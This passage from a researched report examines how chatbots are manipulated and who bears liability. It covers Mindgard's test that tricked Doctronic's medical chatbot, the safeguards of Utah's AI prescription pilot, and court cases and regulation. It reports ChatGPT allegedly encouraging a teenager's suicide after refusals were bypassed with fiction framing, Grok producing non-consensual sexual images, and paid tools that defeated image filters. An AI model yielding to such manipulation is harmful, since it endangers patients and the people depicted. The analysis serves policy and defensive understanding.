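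Mindgard did not show that a doctor would have followed the note. Its testers used their own research accounts, did not request any prescriptions and stayed out of real consultations. Mindgard also sells tools for finding such weaknesses, which gives it an interest in alarming results, as MedCity News (2026) points out. However, it published much of what the chatbot wrote, and Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle did not dispute those outputs in the reply quoted in Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026). He said that a doctor reviews prescriptions nationwide before authorising them, and that all of Doctronic's programmes exclude controlled substances such as the opioid in the test.

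Doctronic's handling of the report was also a weakness. According to Mindgard, it sent Doctronic the findings on 23 January, and an employee passed them to an internal team. Two days later, Mindgard received an automatic message that the request was closed. It replied that the problem remained and that it planned to publish, and got another automatic closure notice. Doctronic may have been working on the flaws in the meantime, but Axios reported in March that the flaws persisted, according to the researchers.

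### The Utah pilot's separate controls

Mindgard's findings attracted attention because Doctronic also renews prescriptions in a Utah pilot, under an agreement that temporarily exempts it from some state rules. The Next Web (2026) reports that Doctronic and the state said the testers had attacked the public chatbot, not the system in the pilot.

The state's documents support that reply. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, covers only prescription renewals and expressly excludes Doctronic's other services. Patients use a website Doctronic built for the programme, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Mindgard's results therefore don't show that the pilot's controls failed.

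Under the agreement, a patient first proves their identity through an outside company. This check should prevent anyone from using several accounts to seek extra refills. The patient then photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label, and the system checks that the names match. It also looks up the latest prescription in Surescripts, a national pharmacy database. If the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.

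Next, the chatbot asks how well the drug is working and whether the patient has side effects, allergies or new medical problems. It may renew only drugs on a fixed list of about 190, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The pharmacist can see that an AI system produced the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

These controls should stop the attack on the opioid dose at several points. The drug is not on the list, a patient without a prescription would have nothing to renew, and the dose would not match the pharmacy database. The database is especially useful because nothing the patient types can change it.

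The list is a firm limit only if software outside the model enforces it. The agreement doesn't make clear whether it does, but the state's later update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, describes "hard stops" against dispensing controlled substances without authorisation.

Excluding those drugs also addresses much of an early objection to the pilot. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) reported concerns that patients with an addiction might manipulate the system to get drugs. A smaller group of known users isn't necessarily harmless, since these patients have a stronger motive to manipulate the system than a bored stranger does, and a legitimate reason to be on the site.

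A patient can still lie about anything the database doesn't contain. Alan Smith, a family physician who heads the state's medical licensing board, told the Associated Press that the list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. A patient could leave out the ulcer to avoid a doctor's visit, or because they don't know they have one.

Access to the patient's full health record would help with both. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the state should require this access in the pilot, and the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical board, lists improved record requirements among the changes to the pilot. But records can be out of date, and a patient can withhold a symptom from every doctor.

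### How much the doctors' review proves

The pilot's strongest protection so far is that a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started, and in April asked the state to suspend it immediately. Officials refused, mainly because doctors were reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026).

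But the state plans to relax that protection. Under the agreement, doctors check the first 250 patients' renewals before they go out and the next 1,000 patients' soon afterwards, then only 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* instead puts the first threshold at 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would make the full review last longer. In July 2026, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Doctronic expected to move to automatic refills soon.

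TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the first five months of results. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. According to the state's slides, doctors agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other.

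Multiplying the two shares shows that in about 6.5% of all requests, the system would have renewed a prescription but the doctor wanted to know more. If the system later handled 10,000 requests without improving, it would recommend about 7,200 renewals, including roughly 650 of this kind. Reviewers who sampled 5% to 10% would see between 32 and 65 of the 650, all after the pharmacy had received the prescriptions.

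These results are about ordinary use and provide very little evidence about manipulation, because the doctors judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient had misled the AI, the doctor would have seen the same false history and might well have agreed with the AI, and the case would have counted as a success.

Reviewing only a sample of renewals would probably not catch a dishonest patient. If someone lied to get four separate renewals, there would be a 19% to 34% chance that a doctor would review at least one of them, and the doctor might not spot the lie. Doctronic's proposal also provides for a language model to check every conversation, though this second model may share some of the first one's weaknesses.

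### What the dispute leaves open

The pilot has a separate website but may use the same model as Doctronic's public chatbot. Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, describes prescription refills as a good fit for its "current health assistant capabilities" and assigns that assistant to question patients. This suggests that the pilot and the public chatbot share at least some technology. If they do, tricks that work on one may also work on the other, and the pilot would have to rely on its outside checks. Doctronic could settle this by publishing which parts the two systems share.

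The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged Mindgard's report in its update and concluded that the pilot's guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm to "typical users". That may be true, but it doesn't cover people who invent a government announcement to manipulate the chatbot. Against deliberate attackers, the office offers only the hard stops on controlled substances.

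It also reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. Someone who had lied to get a refill would be unlikely to report it, and a patient harmed by an unsuitable refill might not link the harm to it for months. The agreement requires monthly figures on accepted and refused requests, complaints, and how often doctors agree with the system, but not on attempted manipulation. The state could add that fairly easily, since the system has to log every decision.

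Pavelle told Axios that the company continuously runs adversarial tests. The state's slides also mention an independent evaluation, but they describe its task as validating the data that Doctronic reports. Accurate data on ordinary patients would not show how well the system resists attack.

The question matters more as Utah approves more systems. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state's pilots now also include Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that the slides mention about 40 further proposals. Each system may have different controls, so a good record for one would be poor evidence about the rest.

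### Few attacks or strong defences?

A regulated service can have no recorded cases of successful manipulation simply because few people have tried. For example, if one patient in a hundred tries to manipulate a chatbot, once each, and one attempt in ten succeeds, the chatbot's defences are poor. But by the formula for repeated attempts, there is a 78% chance that a pilot with 250 patients would include no successful attempts.

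Doctronic says its public chatbot serves tens of thousands of people a day. With 20,000 daily users and the same two rates, about 20 manipulation attempts would succeed every day. The pilot would look much safer in a comparison of the two records, although the systems in this example are equally easy to manipulate.

Patients are safer when fewer people try to manipulate a chatbot, but attempts can increase quickly if the service grows or someone publishes a trick that works. An operator that has mistaken a low number of attacks for strong defences may remove human review just as attacks become more common.

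A fair comparison would give the same testers the same goals and equal time on public and regulated services, with test identities that get them past enrolment. It would also record separately whether they obtained harmful text, a false entry in a medical record, or an actual prescription. In the Utah case, Mindgard got the public chatbot to produce harmful text and something close to a false record entry. The pilot's controls mainly protect against an improper prescription, so the two sides were partly arguing about different outcomes.

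The regulated service would probably do better on prescriptions and other actions, since it can check them against outside records. The comparison is harder to predict for harmful text. Mindgard thought the drug-making instructions it obtained would have been harder to get from ChatGPT or Claude.

### What restriction costs

Caution takes up doctors' time and makes patients wait. In Utah, the system referred 28% of requests to a doctor, and the doctors considered 31% of these referrals, or nearly 9% of all requests, unnecessary. The state's AI office welcomes such caution in a new system, but in the long run it would reduce the convenience that the pilot is meant to provide.

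Scripted chatbots have more trouble keeping their users. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* says they treat common mental disorders effectively, but that up to 96% of users may drop out of digital treatments without human guidance. That is an upper figure for digital treatments in general, so it doesn't show how many people leave because a chatbot is scripted. Generative chatbots respond to what each person has written, which probably makes people more likely to keep using them.

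Some of those who leave may turn to a general chatbot. For *It happened to be the perfect thing*, Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 people who used generative chatbots such as ChatGPT for their mental health. The participants described strong engagement and benefits such as better relationships and recovery from loss. They also wanted better safety guardrails, so they weren't simply looking for a chatbot with fewer rules. The study doesn't show that they had left a restricted service to use a general chatbot.

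Researchers have begun to compare therapy chatbots directly with general ones. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a purpose-built therapy chatbot, ChatGPT, or a group that only filled in assessments, in a trial concerning depression, anxiety and well-being. A similar trial could also record which chatbot people choose after the study ends.

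That choice could determine whether a strict service makes people safer overall. Suppose that 1,000 people want help, and that a general chatbot gives dangerous advice to 1% of its users, a moderately restricted service to 0.2%, and a very strict one to 0.1%. If the strict service drives 200 people to the general chatbot, about 2.8 people in total get dangerous advice, compared with about 2.2 if the moderate service drives away 20. If the strict service drives away only 50, its total falls to about 1.5, making it the safer option.

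These numbers are invented, and operators know least about the rate at which people leave. They could start by asking patients who stop using a service what they use instead. A patient who finds Doctronic's renewal system too restrictive may not need to change companies, because Doctronic also offers a free, anonymous public chatbot.

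## Who answers for a manipulated chatbot: laws, investigations and court cases

When a user manipulates a chatbot into causing harm, courts and regulators are still working out how much responsibility falls on the user, the operator, the developer of the model, and any social platform that spread the output. Even when the user seems clearly to blame, victims often can't find that person or recover any money from them, and a company may have been able to prevent the harm.

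### Users

An operator can punish a user who breaks its terms of use, usually by closing the account. Most trolls risk nothing worse, because tricking a chatbot is not generally a crime in itself. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to see information don't break the main federal hacking law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. That law therefore probably doesn't cover talking a car dealer's bot into a silly promise. A user who reads another customer's file through a prompt injection has a weaker defense, because they were never entitled to see it.

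A user can commit a crime with a chatbot's output whether or not they had to trick the chatbot to get it. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal offence to publish intimate images of real people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent. Police have also arrested people for using Grok to make sexual images of children. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) quotes a court filing in which xAI says it had suspended 52,222 accounts so far that year. It had also sent 73,604 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and it counted at least 244 resulting arrests. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports, though several reports may concern the same person and some investigations were probably still under way.

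xAI made that filing in a lawsuit against one of its own users, whom it accuses of making child abuse images with Grok. Its terms contain an indemnity, a promise by the user to cover losses that they cause the company, and xAI wants him to pay for the lawsuits that his victims bring against it. Even if xAI wins, this only lets it pass on the bill. The victims can still sue the company, and one man is unlikely to be able to pay what several of them might win.

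A user can break a chatbot's terms of use without having to get past a safeguard. Another lawsuit against xAI alleges that a man made more than 7,000 abuse images from one photograph of his stepdaughter, and that he chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other models. If so, he broke xAI's rules but may have met little resistance from its software. Techdirt also points out that Elon Musk had joined in the craze for bikini pictures that preceded these lawsuits. He asked Grok to put his own head on one and replied "perfect" to the result.

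xAI has also used its terms against a woman who says she is a victim. The commentator Ashley St. Clair sued in New York over sexually explicit images of her that she says Grok generated, and xAI sued her in Texas, saying its terms didn't allow her to bring the case in New York. A Texas judge refused on 20 October to dismiss xAI's suit (Clough, 2026, *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*). Three weeks earlier, a California judge had declined to pause a proposed class action by other women or move it to Texas (Konnath, 2026, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). Neither ruling decides who is responsible for the images, but a victim who has an account may first have to argue about where she can sue. People who never had an account haven't agreed to these terms.

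Companies have more to gain from suing people who sell ways around safeguards, since one seller can serve many users. Microsoft sued such a group in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. It alleged that the defendants had stolen access keys from paying customers of its Azure OpenAI service, written software to bypass the service's image filters, and sold access to other people. Microsoft later named four defendants in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said users of the network had made sexual images of celebrities. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on.

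The alleged theft makes this case simpler than an ordinary jailbreak, because nobody in the group had a right to use the accounts. It also exposes a weakness of identity checks, since Microsoft knew whose accounts they were but not who was using them.

### Operators

The best-known ruling on an operator's responsibility is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after the journey, and Air Canada refused to pay.

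Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the information its chatbot had given Moffatt. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on its answers. It awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

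Moffatt had asked an honest question, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. It still suggests how a court might treat a manipulated chatbot, because a claim of this kind depends on whether the customer reasonably relied on what the bot said. Chris Bakke could hardly claim to have relied on the one-dollar car deal he tricked the dealer's bot into accepting. The operator would have a weaker defence if an attacker used an indirect injection, such as a false discount planted in a page that the bot reads. A customer who believed the discount would have done nothing wrong, so the operator would probably have to honour it or pay compensation, and try to recover the money from the attacker or from its own suppliers.

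California has since ruled out a defence much like the one the tribunal rejected. Under a state law in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, or that the user was partly at fault.

### Developers and the misuse defence

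OpenAI is making that second kind of argument in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued in August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him, helped him plan his death and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

In its formal answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that his own misuse of ChatGPT had contributed to any harm. It cited its terms of use, which required parental consent for users under 18, prohibited using the service for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards, and had users accept that they should not rely on its output as their only source of information. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had shown signs of risk well before he began using it.

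The family replies that he used ChatGPT as OpenAI designed it to be used. According to their complaint, he got past some refusals by saying that he was writing a story, after ChatGPT itself had told him that it could discuss the subject for that purpose. The complaint also says that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without stopping the conversations. OpenAI's own figure also supports the family's case, because ChatGPT could have done more on each of the 100 occasions when it recommended help.

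Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence only if it was the sole cause of the harm and was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI will probably find it hard to prove that the misuse was unforeseeable. By the time Adam Raine died, the DAN jailbreak had been public for more than two years, and presenting a request as fiction was one of the best-known techniques.

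OpenAI has a stronger defence on some other points. A chatbot that refused every story about suicide would turn down legitimate requests from many novelists. OpenAI also admitted only after the death that its safeguards weaken in long conversations, so the family would need other evidence of what the company knew beforehand. Even if the misuse defence doesn't clear OpenAI of liability, it could save the company a lot of money, because a jury can divide the blame. If the jury set the loss at $10 million and put 30% of the fault on the user, the family would receive about $7 million.

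The court must also decide whether product liability law applies. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software based service", and the strict rules on defective products do not cover services. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, however, a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot as a product because the claims concerned particular design features. The judge was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. OpenAI may also rely on Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what other people post. National Law Review considers this highly unlikely to work, which seems right for text that ChatGPT itself has written.

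*Raine* is now one of 12 cases that a San Francisco court is handling together. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises eight of them, including five about the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Four of the eight also argue that breaking California's criminal law against aiding or encouraging suicide was negligent in itself. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described the families as still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible.

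The misuse defence is weaker when the injured person was not the user. One man killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his belief that she was spying on him. His estate is suing OpenAI in federal court, and hers is suing in state court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April the federal judge allowed both suits to continue, because ChatGPT's part in one death may differ from its part in the other. He didn't rule on whether OpenAI was to blame. OpenAI can argue that the son caused both deaths, but it can't reduce what it might owe the mother's estate by arguing that she misused ChatGPT.

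OpenAI's terms do not bind states either. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against the company (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Many of the claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta, so they may depend more on how OpenAI designed and promoted ChatGPT than on what any one user typed.

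### Grok's images of real people

Just before Christmas 2025, half a year after Grok's antisemitic replies, X added an "edit image" button to Grok that worked on any picture on the platform, according to an AFP report in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. Users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, including children, and the results appeared in public.

Several groups tried to measure how much of this there was. AI Forensics, a research organisation, studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Of these, 81% showed people who appeared to be women, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The ages are rough estimates by Google's Gemini model. Some of the adults may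 have asked for the pictures of themselves.

The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 200,000 a day. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites the Center's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The true number of illegal images may differ, because a sexualised picture of a child doesn't meet the legal definition in every country.

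Most of these users probably didn't need a jailbreak. They wrote a short request and Grok carried it out. The operator's decision to put an image editor with weak limits on a social network therefore mattered more than users' cleverness. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. She argues that Grok's missing guardrails were no accident. Le Monde reported in March that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value.

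Musk warned that people who made illegal images would face consequences. On 9 January, X limited image requests in replies to paying subscribers, which made users easier to trace but did not make the pictures less harmful. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. By 15 January, X had told the British regulator Ofcom that it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the measures but kept its investigation open.

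The measures did not work completely. According to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when Reuters testers said the people in them had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on the platform. The Reuters test is better evidence that the new limits were weak, because content that stays online is a failure of moderation and may date from before the restrictions.

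### The investigations of X

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026, gave it four days to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January under the UK's Online Safety Act. The Act requires social platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to prevent it, and remove it quickly once they know about it. These duties apply to X however the image was made. A platform can't defend itself by saying that a user broke its rules, because its duties include planning for users who do.

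However, the Act only partly covers chatbots. It applies to services where users can encounter content from other users, which includes Grok's account on X, but it doesn't clearly apply to a chatbot that one person uses alone. Ofcom said this was why it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app and website. The same picture could therefore be covered if Grok made it in a thread on X but not if Grok made it in a private chat, at least until somebody shared it.

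Ofcom still got some changes to the separate service. In January, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) blocked images of real people in revealing clothes. It later stopped users in Britain from making or viewing pornography with Grok's image tool, and stopped Grok's companion characters from having sexually explicit conversations with them. The restriction on the image tool identifies British users by their IP addresses, so a user whose connection appears to come from another country may get round it without manipulating the model.

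The investigation was still open in the autumn. According to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), a case page last updated on 14 October, Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had discovered a fault, largely unrelated to Grok, that let accounts see some pornography without passing X's age checks. X fixed it, and Ofcom set aside the questions about protecting children without making a finding. If Ofcom provisionally finds a breach of the remaining duties, X can respond before a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in extreme cases a court can order internet providers to block a site.

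The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists two main questions. One is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, including illegal images and violence against women. The other is whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before introducing functions that would greatly change those risks.

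X's own risk reports look like a problem for the company. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual reports assessed Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk and considered its controls adequate. Vergnolle concludes from the legal and technical links between X and Grok that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it. If the Commission disagreed, a platform could escape its duties by moving a risky function into a separate company.

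The Commission had not announced an outcome by early December. Its record suggests a decision may take a long time. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reports more than a dozen proceedings under the Act since 2023 and fines against only three companies, among them €120 million for X. That fine predated the Grok investigation and concerned other matters, such as X's paid verification badges. The Commission tells critics that its decisions have to hold up in court.

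Britain's government promised in January to criminalise creating intimate images without consent and to ban apps made for the purpose, according to NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*. A Minnesota law allows civil penalties of up to $500,000 against companies whose AI tools make such images and lets victims seek damages. xAI sued to overturn it on free-speech grounds three days before it took effect on 1 August. CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit* reports that a judge let the law take effect while the case continues, partly because xAI had waited three months to sue. The court has not yet decided the free-speech question.

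### How hard must a system be to abuse?

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child abuse material. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reports that the agreement also forbids companies to market a system without reasonable safety measures to prevent such material. The ban therefore covers general tools like Grok as well as apps sold for that purpose.

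The word "reasonable" matters a great deal for jailbreaks. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, which covers the position its members took in March, describes an exemption for systems with effective safety measures. A strict reading of "effective" could make a company liable for every successful jailbreak, and no developer could prevent them all. A reasonableness test lets a regulator consider how much work the jailbreak took. A system that generates a nude image of a stranger on request should fail the test, and one that takes a specialist team seven hours to break might well pass.

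The Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so companies don't yet know exactly what the ban covers. National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce it, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the ban's first day the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. It did so under the Digital Services Act, which can be applied to the app stores and search engines that lead users to an app even when the app's maker is hard to find.

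### What the AI Act asks of models and of services

Most of the AI Act's rules on manipulation fall into two groups that apply to different companies at different times. The first covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which operators build products on. Developers must document these models for the companies that use them. Developers of the most capable models, classed under the Act as posing "systemic risk", must also carry out adversarial testing, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

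These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Since that day, chatbots have also had to tell users that they are dealing with AI (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

The Act sets no maximum attack success rate for adversarial testing such as FAR.AI's. A developer could therefore find jailbreaks through thorough testing and still comply, provided it dealt adequately with the serious risks. The duty also applies to the model wherever it is used, so it protects users of both a clinic's chatbot and a free public one. But it doesn't cover faults that the clinic introduces through its own documents and software.

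The second group of rules would cover those faults. It applies to high-risk systems, which include AI that decides who gets credit or a job and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Their providers must consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. They must also make the system resistant to outsiders' attempts to change its behaviour or output, and design it so that people can supervise it.

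Under that definition, a loan applicant telling a bank's assistant to ignore its rules is surely foreseeable, and so is trolling, given the incidents of the past decade. The provider would have to plan for both, and forbidding them in its terms would not be enough.

But these duties are not yet in force. ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act’s Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026) reports that the EU postponed them by up to 16 months, nine days before the first large group was due to apply. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

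The EU's medical device rules already require manufacturers to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse, and financial firms already have to test the security of their computer systems. The delay therefore leaves a smaller gap in these sectors than in services that help people apply for jobs, which have fewer such rules. Not every chatbot in a regulated sector counts as high-risk. One that only gives a clinic's opening hours will stay outside the high-risk duties after 2028, even if users can easily manipulate it.

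### Companion chatbots

Sector rules work badly for chatbots that people treat as friends, because no sector regulator covers companionship. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, defines companion chatbots by what they can do. It covers systems that give humanlike answers and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations, and exempts bots that only serve customers or play a part in a video game. A general chatbot with a memory might therefore be covered even if its operator doesn't call it a companion.

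The operator must have a published procedure to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and it must refer users at risk to crisis services. It must remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing these users sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

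SB 243 contains no exception for users who trick the chatbot. An operator could still argue that a determined user defeated a sound procedure, but how well that argument works would depend largely on the trick. A procedure that fails whenever a user mentions a story would be hard to defend after *Raine*. Many of the duties towards minors have a different weakness, because they depend on the operator knowing the user's age and a 15-year-old can claim to be 30.

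China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 went much further than California's law. It would have required operators to have a person take over the conversation when a user spoke of suicide, and to contact a guardian or another named person. It also proposed a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a security assessment for services with more than a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

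A human takeover would be a stronger safeguard than another automatic message, because a person can notice when a "story" is no longer fiction. It would also give trolls a new reaction to provoke. If 20 million people used a service each day and one in 10,000 of them typed a false threat to see what happened, staff would have to answer 2,000 false threats a day. An operator can contact these users afterwards to discourage repeats, but only if it knows who they are. The rule therefore pushes open platforms towards the identity checks that regulated ones use.

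### Medical software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and judges that intent mainly by what the maker claims. The rules therefore cover a therapy chatbot whose maker claims it treats depression. They usually don't cover a general chatbot whose operator says it doesn't give medical advice, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

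In 2016, Congress exempted general wellness software and some tools that help clinicians make decisions and let them check the reasons for a recommendation. The exemption for clinicians' tools doesn't cover software that advises patients directly. A chatbot that helps people relax may need no approval while one that treats anxiety does, even though both could use the same model and be vulnerable to the same tricks.

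The FDA had not authorised any generative chatbot for mental health when its advisers discussed them in November 2025. The cost of authorisation can drive companies away from the market. Woebot closed its app in June 2025, and its founder gave the difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements as a main reason. A company can avoid that cost by offering much the same conversation as "wellness", so the rules may burden the most cautious firms most.

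A company that seeks FDA approval for a device with an internet connection has to show how it will find and fix security weaknesses after the device is on sale. Prompt injection very likely counts as such a weakness. That duty would have been useful when Mindgard reported its findings to Doctronic. But the states, not the FDA, decide who may prescribe drugs, which is how Utah could arrange its own pilot.

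The duties below therefore depend more on what a chatbot does and what its operator claims about it than on whether it is open to the public. General law on negligence and misleading statements applies to the chatbots in both columns.

| Duty | Open platform | Regulated deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they are talking to AI (EU, since August 2026) | Yes | Yes |
| Take reasonable measures against sexual images of real people without consent (EU, since December 2026) | Yes, if it can make images | Yes, if it can make images |
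| Test the most capable models by attacking them (EU, enforceable since August 2026) | The model's developer | The model's developer, not a separate operator |
| Assess risks to society (EU Digital Services Act) | Only as part of a very large platform or search engine | Rarely |
| Prevent and remove illegal content (UK Online Safety Act) | Where users can share content; private chats fall partly in a gap | Rarely |
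| Have a procedure for suicide and self-harm (California, since January 2026) | If it can act as a companion | If it can act as a companion |
| Plan for foreseeable misuse, resist tampering and allow human supervision (EU, high-risk systems) | No, unless its provider offers it for a high-risk use | If high-risk, from December 2027 or August 2028; medical device rules already cover foreseeable misuse |
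| Get authorisation as a medical device (US) | Usually not, if its maker claims no medical purpose | If its maker intends it to diagnose or treat and no exemption applies |
| Follow professional rules on matters such as prescribing | No | Yes, unless the regulator grants an exemption |
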